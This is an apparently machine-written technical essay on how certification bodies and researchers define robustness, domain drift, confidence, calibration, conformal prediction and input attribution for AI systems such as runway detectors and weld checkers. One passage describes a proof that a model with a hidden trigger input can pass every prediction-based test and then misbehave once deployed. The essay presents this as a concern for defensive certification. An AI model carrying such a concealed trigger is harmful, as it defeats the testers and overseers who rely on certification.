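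Whether engineers count a condition as nominal can determine whether a model passes. For example, a runway detector might be right on 98 percent of clear images and 70 percent of foggy ones, with fog in 5 percent of all images. If the engineers treat fog as nominal, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70, or 96.6 percent, and the detector meets a correctness requirement of 96 percent. If they treat fog as a robustness condition with its own minimum of 90 percent, the detector fails. An assessor should ask for the list of nominal conditions before looking at any accuracy figure.

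### Tying the claim to a statistical domain

TÜV Austria's auditors avoid some of this trouble by requiring a tighter definition of the domain. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes their scheme, which is based on what the paper calls functional trustworthiness. The developer defines the application domain statistically and sets minimum performance requirements according to the risk. A statistical test on independent samples from the domain then has to show that the system meets those requirements. TÜV Austria's first audit catalogue, presented in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning.

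To define the domain, the developer describes how the data arise in practice, then the technical limits on collecting them, such as camera settings, and finally how to draw a sample. An ordinary operational design domain may list conditions without specifying how often each occurs, so two laboratories could test the same system in the same domain and get different results.

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80 percent of them blue and 20 percent red. If the system classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, its accuracy will be about 80 percent on a random sample from production and 50 percent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are valid. The random sample can be used to estimate how many parts the factory will misjudge, while the balanced sample gives the rare colour enough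 weight for its failures to be noticed. If the required minimum were 75 percent, the system would pass on the random sample and fail on the balanced one.

The statistical test makes it unlikely that a system passes by luck. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90 percent and a system gets 94 of 100 test images right. A system whose true accuracy was only 90 percent would do at least this well about 12 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent limit on false passes, so the system fails. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94 percent, the chance falls to about 3 percent and it passes.

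Narrow margins therefore take many labelled images to confirm. Model A scored 91 percent in dust against a floor of 90.5 percent. To show at the 5 percent level that such a result wasn't luck, the factory would need about 9,300 labelled images taken in dust, so 500 wouldn't be enough.

Testing many conditions also raises the chance of a false pass. If a model falls just short in ten conditions and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent when the tests are independent. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend correcting for this, and the simplest method divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. The correction is needed when a certificate lists the conditions a model can handle, because each entry is a separate claim. It is stricter than necessary when a model must pass all ten tests to get any certificate, because a model that falls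 short in even one condition has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test.

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness itself as "the retention of a certain level of performance under deviations from the application domain". Inside the domain, they treat performance simply as performance. The same test can therefore appear under different headings:

| Test of a runway camera system | ISO/IEC | EASA | Schweighofer and colleagues |
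|---|---|---|---|
| Slight sensor noise, within the domain | Robustness | Stability | Performance in the domain |
| Fog, in a domain that includes fog | Robustness | Robustness in adverse conditions | Performance in the domain |
| Fog, in a domain that excludes fog | Robustness | Robustness in adverse conditions | Robustness |
| Image altered by an attacker | Robustness | Robustness in adverse conditions | Robustness |

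A laboratory could run all four tests once and file the results under whichever headings a customer uses, but a buyer who reads only the summary may misunderstand them. If the domain includes fog, an auditor who follows the TÜV Austria definition puts the fog results in the performance chapter, so a summary of "No robustness problems found" does not cover fog.

### Testing with natural corruptions

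To test performance under changed conditions, engineers need labelled data from those conditions. An easy way to get it is to use a program to add noise, blur or artificial fog to labelled images at several strengths. The labels stay the same, so the engineers can measure accuracy again at each strength. ImageNet-C, a widely used test set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed one score based on the error rate under corruption and another based on how much that rate exceeds the error rate on clean images, so the choice between a floor on performance and a limit on its drop arises here too.

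*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that results for one kind of corruption don't carry over to others. Its example of a usable claim is that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy under a particular kind of noise at a stated severity, and a claim about blur or fog requires a separate test.

An average over corruptions can hide poor performance under one of them. A model that scores 96, 95, 94 and 93 percent under four corruptions and 62 percent under a fifth has an average of 88 percent. It meets an 85 percent minimum for the average, but fails if the minimum applies to each condition, as "any" and "all" require.

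Artificial corruption may also imitate real conditions poorly. Schweighofer and colleagues report that one of the typical mistakes they found in their audits was using filters to simulate certain operating conditions instead of collecting images in them. The model was then neither trained nor tested on images from the real conditions. A simple fog filter lightens the whole picture evenly, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and spreads the light from lamps.

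Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes to an image at the level of pixels, domain, objects, scene and scenario. Simple filters work on pixels, so they can't represent a vehicle where no vehicle should be. The same limit applies to sound. One of the project's test cases is a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of no more than 10 percent wrong words regardless of noise, accent or speaking speed. Engineers can mix recorded noise into clean speech, but people also speak differently in a noisy room, and added noise can't turn one accent into another.

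An engineer who compares the same photograph with and without a blur filter knows that the blur caused any change in the answer. Photographs taken in real fog usually come from other days and perhaps other runways, so fog may not be the only difference. Filters are therefore good for finding weaknesses early, but a claim about performance in fog during service still needs images taken in real fog.

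### When the domain drifts

A corruption test covers conditions that engineers anticipated. Once a system is in service, its inputs may change in ways nobody planned for. This is called domain drift, and it can invalidate a test result that was sound at certification. The change need not be obvious. Schweighofer and colleagues cite research on image classifiers that lost accuracy on newly collected test images, even though the researchers had followed the original collection method.

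Different forms of drift call for different kinds of monitoring. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule for a good weld stays the same, as when a new steel supplier makes the welds shinier. In concept drift, the rule changes. If the plant adopts a stricter standard, for example, some welds that used to be good are now bad, even though the photographs look the same as before.

A monitor can detect covariate shift without labels. In the method Schweighofer and colleagues describe, a neural network first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, because statistical tests work poorly on thousands of pixels at once. The monitor then compares recent values of each number with reference values. If there are 32 numbers and the plant accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm per check, the risk for each comparison is limited to about 0.16 percent.

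An alarm of this kind shows that the inputs have changed, but the change may be harmless. For example, a scratch detector might be right on 99 percent of blue parts and 90 percent of red ones. If 80 percent of the parts are blue, its overall accuracy is 97.2 percent. If the factory switches to equal numbers of each, overall accuracy falls to 94.5 percent. The detector still meets a requirement of 90 percent for each colour, but it no longer meets a requirement of 95 percent overall. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests for drift with measurements of performance.

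Detecting concept drift requires labels, because it does not show in the images. The plant can have an inspector recheck a random sample of 100 welds each week and raise an alarm if the checker got six or more wrong. If the checker is still 98 percent accurate, a false alarm will occur in about 1.5 percent of weeks. If accuracy has fallen to 91 percent, the alarm will be raised in about 90 percent of weeks. A small weekly sample can detect a large fall quickly, but detecting a fall of half a point would take far more labels.

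One metric in the defence list, the Population Stability Index, seems to belong in this section instead. The TAID Working Group gives it as the metric for stability, which the group defines much as EASA does, by how a model responds to small changes in the input. But the index compares how a set of values is distributed in two periods, for example the shares of "good" and "bad" verdicts in January and June. If blur turns 50 "good" verdicts into "bad" and 50 "bad" ones into "good", the shares stay the same and the index is zero, even though 100 verdicts have changed. A plant can use the index to help watch for drift, but it doesn't measure stability as the group defines it.

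Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. Schweighofer and colleagues, with reference to ISO/IEC guidance, list robustness as a quality characteristic and describe it as a level of performance that a system maintains without retraining or a change to its initial configuration. A checker that stays above its performance floor only because the developer retrains it every month is not robust in this sense. The plant's operators may be content with it, but they are relying on the developer's maintenance as well as on the model, and a certificate for the model alone would not cover that maintenance.

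### Can anyone verify "any circumstances"?

Read literally, the ISO/IEC wording is impossible to satisfy. No camera system, for example, can keep its level of performance when its lens is covered. Even if a system did satisfy the definition, a laboratory could not confirm it, because the number of circumstances to test is unlimited.

Defenders reply that the operational design domain limits which circumstances count, so nobody should read the phrase on its own. According to Bayram and Ahmed, the ISO/IEC report similarly states that robustness is usually defined for a specific problem in a particular context. EASA's word "foreseeable" also narrows the claim to conditions that someone can list.

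The reply makes the claim testable in principle, but the list can still be very long. A domain with ten parameters, such as visibility, sun angle and runway surface, and four values for each has 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 combinations. EASA asks applicants to cover all pairs of parameters when they evaluate performance. If the applicant takes this to mean every pair of values, there are 720 pairs, and each test case covers 45 of them, so the testing is manageable. But a test plan that covers every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when fog, a low sun and a wet runway are all present.

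The boundary of a domain is also partly a matter of interpretation, because people describe it in words, and two engineers may disagree about whether light mist counts as fog. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and borrow a standard from product liability law, defining the domain as what an average informed user would understand from the description. A developer can also make any system look robust by defining its domain narrowly. Excluding fog is honest if the crew switches the system off in fog, but the buyer should then ask what share of flights the domain covers.

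Both EASA and TÜV Austria's auditors also treat inputs from outside the domain as a matter of robustness. Nobody can expect a runway detector to find the runway in a black image, but a designer can require the system to detect the problem and hand over to a person or a simpler backup. Schweighofer and colleagues treat an input as out-of-distribution when its probability density in the domain is at or below a small chosen value. Because engineers can't list every such input, the auditors ask developers to name specific scenarios, collect data for each and measure how often the system recognises them. The result supports a claim only about the scenarios tested.

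A system can hand over to a human only if one is available. EASA (2026) has proposed an Issue 03 of its concept paper that extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a distance or not present during the operation. Such a system must not only recognise a black image but also have a backup that performs outside the domain of the model it replaces.

The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, in *Beyond Generalization* (2023), analyse robustness as the relative stability of a target under specified changes. Their analysis fits both families of definitions. In a local proof, the target is the model's answer to one input, and the change is any alteration up to δ. In a fog test, the target is accuracy, and the change is the weather. On this account, "robust under any circumstances" is more an incomplete claim than a very strong one, because it doesn't specify the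 changes. The analysis doesn't settle which target an engineer should choose, so someone who wants unchanged answers and someone who wants few errors would still disagree.

Owotogbe and colleagues turn much the same idea into a requirement for audits. A robustness claim has to specify the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the criterion for acceptance. They drew 43 requirements for audit methods from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81 percent of their ratings, and added a requirement about outside components and suppliers. The survey suggests that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them catch more faulty systems.

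For the runway detector, a complete claim might be that version 3 finds the runway in at least 95 percent of images taken with a named camera in fog with visibility of 800 metres or more. A laboratory could test that claim, and a buyer could compare its conditions with the weather at a particular airport. If the airline changed the camera, it would have to show that the claim still held.

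## Confidence as a model's judgement of its own prediction, and the other uses of the word

In one sense, confidence is a model's evaluation of the quality of a single prediction. A runway detector that has to hand over to the crew in bad conditions needs a signal that separates doubtful answers from sound ones, and most classifiers provide one as a confidence score. Confiance.ai's engineers work on such scores as part of uncertainty quantification, one of the nine sets of tools that IRT SystemX lists for the programme.

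Engineers, regulators and operators also use the word in four other ways:

| Use of "confidence" | What it belongs to | Example from the weld checker |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | One prediction | The checker attaches 0.9 to the verdict "good" |
| Calibrated probability | Scores over many predictions | Of the verdicts scored 0.9, 90 percent are right |
| Statistical confidence level | A test result | With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of verdicts are wrong |
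| Assurance confidence | A claim about the system | An assessor finds the evidence strong enough to accept the checker |
| Trust | A person | An operator accepts the verdict without looking at the weld |

*Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) distinguishes the internal confidence of an algorithm from the external confidence of its user, and one can be high while the other is low. Davis retells a press report about a US Air Force model for classifying targets that was right 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident. In this case, the model's high confidence destroyed the user's confidence in it.

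### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one number per class. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, and the highest of these is the confidence score. With two classes, this gives the confidence formula used earlier, eʳ/(1 + eʳ), where r is the larger number minus the smaller.

Suppose the small classifier from earlier, which answers "good" when 2a − b is positive, uses 2a − b as r. Its confidence in "good" is 0.73 at the point (1, 1) and above 0.99999999 at (10, 1). If all the training examples had values between 0 and 2, nothing in the data supports such certainty at (10, 1). The formula measures how far an input is from the boundary between the classes, and an input can be far from the boundary because it is unlike any of the training examples.

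Specialists separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when two inspectors label the same borderline weld differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, such as a type of joint that never appeared in training. Adding images of that joint to the training data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but adding images does not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

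Estimating epistemic uncertainty while a model is in use is the harder task. IRT SystemX's documentation for a Confiance.ai forecasting and anomaly detection library rates as functionally mature both its error margins on forecasts and its anomaly scores, which take uncertainty into account. It gives "low functional maturity" to a third function, which uses epistemic uncertainty to estimate how reliable the model is at the moment of use, despite encouraging results on some industrial data. This third function is the closest to what the programme means by confidence.

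### Calibration and its error measure

A score of 0.9 is useful as a probability only if about 90 percent of the answers with that score are right. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of two patients whose scans indicate a 0.1 percent and a 30 percent chance of disease. A classifier would call both patients healthy, but a doctor would probably order more tests only for the second.

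The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort predictions into bins with similar confidence scores. For each bin, they take the gap between the average score and the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of all predictions.

For example, a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a score of 0.9, and 480 of these (80 percent) are correct. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.6, and 240 of these (60 percent) are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, so the scores differ from the observed share of correct answers by six percentage points on average. The whole error lies in the high scores, which people are most likely to act on, but the average doesn't show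 this.

The choice of bins can hide calibration error completely. Suppose a model scores 500 predictions at 0.9 and gets 400 right, and scores another 500 at 0.8 and gets 450 right. If the two groups are in separate bins, the calibration error is 0.1. If they share a bin from 0.75 to 0.95, the average score and the share of correct answers are both 0.85, so the error is zero. A requirement on calibration error therefore has to specify the bins as well as the maximum error.

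Developers can often repair calibration without retraining. In temperature scaling, which Davis describes as the most popular method, they divide the numbers that go into the softmax by a constant. If the 1,000 predictions above have two classes, dividing by 1.585 lowers the scores of 0.9 to 0.8, which matches the results. It also lowers the scores of 0.6 to 0.56, which is slightly too low. The calibration error falls from 0.06 to about 0.015, but every answer stays the same, so a lower calibration error doesn't mean that the model makes fewer mistakes.

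### Calibrated scores that are no help

If 98 percent of welds are good, a checker that labels every image "good" with 0.98 confidence has a calibration error of zero. But its scores can't help anyone decide which welds to recheck, because they are all the same, and it mislabels every bad weld with 98 percent confidence.

An inspector here needs failure prediction, which Thome, a computer scientist in Paris, lists separately from calibration in a lecture on uncertainty quantification. Failure prediction methods are meant to separate a trained model's right answers from its wrong ones, and researchers evaluate them by how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. One common metric is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The checker that always reports 0.98 gets 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair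 is a tie.

A model can also rank its right answers above its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and scores every right answer 0.55 and every wrong one 0.45. Its calibration error is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45, which is very high. An inspector could use these scores to find every error, but an engineer who needed probabilities for a risk calculation could not use them until somebody had recalibrated them. The phrase "quality of one prediction" covers both needs, so a buyer who asks for good confidence scores should say which is meant.

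A plant that acts on the scores sets a threshold and sends every prediction below it to a person. Davis describes a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system accepts, and risk, the error rate among those cases. At a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts 600 of the 1,000 predictions above, and 120 of those 600 are wrong, so coverage is 60 percent and risk is 20 percent. Without a threshold, risk is 28 percent. If the plant can tolerate a risk of only 10 percent, no threshold on these scores will meet that limit.

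Sources disagree on which attribute confidence belongs under. The TAID Working Group makes "uncertainty calibration" one of five metrics for reliability. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which presents an inspection system for industrial surfaces, counts sending low-confidence cases to human review as part of being "robustness-aware", but says the term implies no guarantee of robustness. A supplier could therefore report the same test of confidence scores under uncertainty, reliability or robustness.

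### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model, even one with badly calibrated scores.

If a model estimates weld depth and its developers want the reported range to miss the true depth at most 10 percent of the time, they need labelled welds that were not used in training, say 99 of them. They compute the model's error on each weld, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. If that error is 0.9 mm, the system reports every later estimate as plus or minus 0.9 mm.

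If a new weld comes from the same production as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, which is why the 90th place is used. This holds regardless of how the model works or what shape the distribution of errors has.

A fixed margin is too wide for easy welds and too narrow for hard ones. SuperCowPowers' *Model Confidence*, a software project's guide, describes a common refinement that divides each prediction's error by the model's estimate of that error's spread. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, each weld's margin is 1.8 times its estimated spread, so a weld with a spread of 0.3 mm gets a margin of 0.54 mm and one with 0.6 mm gets 1.08 mm.

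For a classifier, the developers can use 1 minus the score of the correct label in place of the error. If the resulting threshold is 0.6, the system reports every label with a score of at least 0.4. An image that scores 0.9 for "good" gets only that label. An image that scores 0.55 for "good" and 0.45 for "bad" gets both labels and goes to an inspector.

The guarantee is an average over cases. If 10 percent of images are foggy, a runway system could meet a 90 percent target by being right on every clear image and wrong on every foggy one. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, an installation's true rate typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points, and with 999 by about one. Specialists call this rate "coverage", a word also used for the share of cases a system accepts, which is a different quantity. A system that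 always reported both "good" and "bad" would have 100 percent coverage in the conformal sense, so a test report also needs to state the size of the sets.

### Confidence in a test result

A statistical confidence level describes a test procedure. Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. Engineers therefore report, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

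The 95 percent describes the test method. If the true rate is 0.1 percent or more, the system passes this test less than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent isn't the probability that this system meets the limit, which also depends on what engineers knew beforehand. It doesn't distinguish an easy weld from a difficult one. A system that produces no confidence scores can still have a test result at 95 percent confidence.

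One failure in the run would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,740. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the run would need about three billion trials without a failure, so testing alone can't support the strictest aviation requirements.

The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. If the 3,000 trials are images from 30 landings, 100 from each, and the detector tends to fail on either all the images from a landing or none of them, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate per landing is then about 9.5 percent. The result also applies only to the model that engineers tested. Davis points out that retraining the same network from a different random start can shift its accuracy, and gives the example of a hypothetical classifier whose accuracy averages 85 percent but ranges from 82 to 88 percent.

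Metrologists, who specialise in measurement, use "uncertainty" similarly. The British AI Standards Hub uses it for the spread of values that a measured quantity could reasonably have. When that quantity is a system's accuracy, "uncertainty quantification" means putting error bars on a test result, whereas Confiance.ai's uncertainty quantification tools put them on predictions.

### "An adequate level of confidence"

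EASA uses the word "confidence" in its definition of learning assurance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it, learning assurance covers all the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting machine learning constituent must satisfy its requirements at a specified level of performance and have sufficient generalisation and robustness.

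Here confidence is the strength of the case for a claim, as judged by people, and it has no unit. The phrase predates the use of machine learning in aviation. EASA defines conventional development assurance in nearly the same words, except that it refers to errors in requirements, design and implementation. For conventional software, engineers reach an adequate level of confidence by completing the reviews, tests and records that the assurance level requires, and no formula converts that work into a number such as 0.95.

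A test at 95 percent confidence can be part of an assurance case, but an assessor may still reject the test because the images came from the wrong airports or because the test team had tuned the model on them. The calculation assumes that neither problem exists, whereas assurance confidence depends on whether that assumption is correct.

Confiance.ai also has this sense. *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, an overview of the programme's approach, sets the aim of "justified trust" in a system's capability to deliver its intended services, which is close to what EASA calls adequate confidence.

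EASA's own concept paper uses "confidence" in connection with evidence, run-time scores, data sources and people's trust in a system. In the section on operations, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether the "level of confidence in the output" matches the expected level, which must refer to a run-time score. EASA also notes that pilots who use different data sources may have different levels of confidence in them. In an example about finding damage in images, it warns that inspectors who are very confident in a system may check less thoroughly.

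### Trust, and the French word

The last of those meanings is trust. An inspector forms an attitude to a system from a screen, some past results and perhaps a certificate. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls such things cues, and notes that both the way cues present a system's qualities and the way people judge them add noise. A confidence score is also a cue, and a score of 0.97 may reassure an operator whether or not anyone has checked its calibration. A 2026 EASA discussion paper also uses the word in a wider sense, listing "public confidence" among the things that AI functions can affect.

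The overlap is hard to avoid in French, because "confiance" means both trust and confidence. Trustworthy AI is "IA de confiance", and a confidence interval is an "intervalle de confiance". CEA-List (2021), a French research institute in the programme, announced in English that the "trustworthy AI" programme had produced tools for the "quantification of prediction confidence intervals". In French, both phrases would contain "confiance", the word in the programme's name.

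Translation alone does not explain the confusion. The ISO/IEC definition that Mattioli and colleagues cite describes trust as the degree to which a stakeholder "has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended". Conversely, English-speaking researchers have used "trust" and "trustworthiness" to describe a model's individual predictions. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (2024) writes of a network's trust in its own prediction. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) reserves "trust" for a subjective measure between people and gives a single prediction a "trustworthiness" score, based on whether it has certain demonstrable characteristics. "Confidence", "trust" and "trustworthiness" can therefore all refer to a number attached to one output.

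### The FAA's "level of confidence"

The FAA has told industry that it expects applicants to set requirements on several characteristics of a trained model and to provide evidence for each. One of these characteristics is the level of confidence, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report as "a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the model output calculation is".

The words "quantitative" and "statistical" rule out "confidence" meaning a user's trust or an assessor's judgement, but they leave two possible meanings. For the altitude adviser, one applicant might attach a calibrated probability to each recommendation. Another might show by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99 percent of recommendations are within 500 feet of the best altitude. Only the first approach gives the pilot a figure to look at in flight, though the second provides more information about the adviser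 as a whole.

The FAA lists expected error separately, so the level of confidence is presumably more than average accuracy. It may be a number for each output or a confidence level for the error estimate, and the wording fits either. Either way, it differs from EASA's "adequate level of confidence", despite the near-identical phrase. A European applicant who responded with a well-documented development process would not be giving the FAA what it asked for.

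### When conditions change

Calibration and conformal coverage both rely on new cases resembling old ones, so domain drift can make both unreliable even if the model stays the same. If the scratch detector scores every verdict 0.972, it is perfectly calibrated while its accuracy is 97.2 percent. When the new mix of colours lowers its accuracy to 94.5 percent, the score is 2.7 percentage points too high.

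The conformal guarantee fails because a new case is no longer equally likely to take every place in the ranking. Suppose the errors in weld depth were spread evenly between 0 and 1 mm, which puts the threshold near 0.9 mm. If a worn sensor spreads them evenly between 0 and 1.5 mm, a margin of 0.9 mm contains the true depth only 60 percent of the time, though the screen still shows 90 percent. New labelled welds would correct the threshold, but someone first has to notice that it is wrong.

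CSET considers well-calibrated uncertainty achievable in the laboratory, though not easy, and sees changed conditions as the main difficulty. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) go further in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They prove that for some pairs of one sound and one compromised model, no test of predictions can tell the two apart before deployment.

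Their proof builds such a pair. For example, two weld checkers could be identical except that one also reacts strongly to an infrared channel. If that channel reads zero in all the certification data, the two checkers give the same answers with the same scores, so their accuracy, calibration error and conformal threshold are equal. If the channel then switches on at a new plant, the checker that reacts to it starts to reject sound welds. An engineer could have found the difference in advance only by examining how each model uses its inputs.

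In a numerical check, Shakhovska and colleagues let the hidden input vary slightly during certification instead of holding it at zero. At spreads up to 0.1, the two models' conformal coverage differed by less than 0.005, while a measure of how differently they used their inputs stayed near 0.4. They also tested a monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs. On texts about climate, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors up to six years ahead, and using it to withhold doubtful answers cut errors by 28 percent. A buyer would also want to know how many answers were withheld to achieve that reduction.

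The theorem is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It proves that bad pairs exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues state that it does not imply that deployed models typically contain such an input. Measuring ordinary accuracy would also expose the faulty checker if the certification sample included images with the infrared channel on. The result applies most strongly to deliberate sabotage, where an attacker picks a trigger that no tester will think of.

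### Language models that state their own confidence

A language model can include a confidence percentage with its answer if a user asks for one. A developer can instead look at the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results. For example, a model may output a confidence of 95 percent but give the same answer only seven times out of ten.

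*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, required models to state a confidence between 0 and 100 percent with each answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about 3 percent of the questions right but stated high confidence in nearly every answer, so its calibration error was about 90 percentage points.

Part of that gap arises because the designers kept questions that leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90 percent confidence, and gets 900 right. If an examiner keeps only the 100 it got wrong, its calibration error on the new test is 0.9. The result is still relevant to industry, because users also tend to bring a model their hardest cases, but it doesn't measure calibration on ordinary work.

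Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues rewarded a small language model for correct answers and subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model has a 70 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward. On questions of the kind used in training, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model they rewarded only for correct answers, and accuracy was about the same. Calibration also improved on other kinds of questions, but much less completely. Simpler models have the same weakness when conditions change.

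### Evidence for a certificate, or an aid in operation

Some engineers see confidence as an aid in operation. *Uncertainty consistency (calibration)*, from the documentation of a testing tool made by the German company EFS, calls for a model to assess itself reliably so that a fallback can take over when it is unsure. EASA's concept paper likewise treats output confidence as something to monitor in flight, and asks that users' training include procedures for what to do when the monitor responds. On this view, a confidence score helps a crew with the next landing. The score can't show that the detector is fit for use in flight, because it comes from the same parameters as the answer and a fault in them can corrupt both. The low maturity that IRT SystemX reports and the proof by Shakhovska and colleagues strengthen the case for caution.

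Those who would accept confidence as evidence point out that calibration is as measurable as accuracy. An independent laboratory can check it on labelled data, and the TAID list already includes it among its reliability metrics. The FAA's expectation of requirements and evidence on the level of confidence also makes most sense on this view. They can also argue that leaving the scores out of certification would be inconsistent if a detector is safe only because it hands over when its score is low. The score is then part of the safety function, and an assessment that ignores it does not cover the system that will fly.

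That argument seems right to the extent that the system acts on the score. But the evidence is then the laboratory's record of how the scores performed, and a high score alone is not enough. For the weld checker, the plant might claim that verdicts with a score above 0.95 are wrong at most once in a thousand. To support this at the 95 percent confidence level, it needs about 3,000 independent verdicts above 0.95, all checked and none wrong. An assessor then has to decide whether those welds represent the plant's production well enough to give adequate confidence in the claim. If the developer later recalibrates the scores, different verdicts may pass the 0.95 mark, and the plant will have to support the claim again.

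## Explainability as input attribution or as information a person can use

A low confidence score can send a weld to an inspector, but it doesn't show why the weld is doubtful. Engineers and regulators call a system explainable if it can supply that kind of information, though they disagree about what the information has to be. Many machine learning engineers mean input attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much that part contributed to the output. Europe's aviation regulator means information that a particular person can understand and use. Others doubt that certification needs explanations and would rely on the system's measured behaviour instead.

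### Four ways to score the inputs

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the main attribution methods work. Suppose a weld checker receives two signals. Signal a is 1 if the photograph shows a crack and 0 if it doesn't, and signal b is the same for a hole. The checker outputs 1, rejecting the weld, if at least one signal is 1 (a logical OR). One weld has both a crack and a hole, and an engineer wants to know how much each contributed to the rejection.

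Occlusion is the most direct method. The engineer removes one input, runs the model again and takes the change in output as the score. For a photograph, the engineer covers one patch at a time and draws the scores as a heat map. For the small checker, the engineer sets a signal to a baseline value, here 0 for "off". Without the crack, the checker still rejects the weld because of the hole, so the output stays at 1 and the crack scores 0. The hole scores 0 for the same reason, although the two defects are the only causes of the rejection.

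Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. They need a smooth function, such as a + b − ab, which matches OR for all four on/off combinations. Its rate of change with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is 1, so the crack again scores 0, as does the hole. Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, averages the rate along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input. Both signals rise together from 0 to 1 along this path, and the rate for each falls from 1 to 0, so each defect scores 1/2.

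A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single input. The best-known method, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes variants of the input with some parts switched off and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. These scores, and so the explanation, depend on how the software is set to weight the variants. The weld has four variants. With equal weights, the best-fitting formula is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, so each defect scores 0.5. If the engineer divides a variant's weight by four for each signal that is off, each defect scores only 0.2.

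Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953, as part of game theory, to divide a team's winnings among its players. The engineer starts from the baseline, switches the inputs on one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages the credits over every possible order. Whichever of the crack and the hole comes first changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, which here is 1. An exact calculation for 30 regions of a photograph would involve more than a billion combinations, so tools such as SHAP often use samples or shortcuts.

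| Method | Score for the crack | Score for the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local surrogate, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local surrogate, reduced weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What to do when the scores disagree

Each of these results is calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. Occlusion shows whether the verdict would change if one defect alone disappeared. This is what a welder who plans to repair only the crack needs to know, and the result of zero correctly shows that the repair would not change the verdict. Shapley values divide responsibility for the rejection between the defects.

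Each method also fails to distinguish some cases. If the checker had a third input that it ignored, occlusion would score that input 0 too, so a reader couldn't tell a real defect from an unused signal. Shapley values would distinguish them. But if the checker rejected a weld only when both defects were present, repairing either one would change the verdict, and occlusion would score each defect 1. The Shapley values would still be 1/2 each, as for OR, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether one repair would be enough.

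Scores also depend on which output the engineer explains. The OR checker might add its two signals and reject the weld if the total is above 0.5. Removing the crack lowers the total from 2 to 1 but leaves the verdict unchanged, so the crack scores 1 for the total and 0 for the verdict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a checklist of what to report with an attribution, which starts with the model and the exact output. The second item is the unit that receives a score, because readers can't directly compare scores for single pixels with scores for larger regions.

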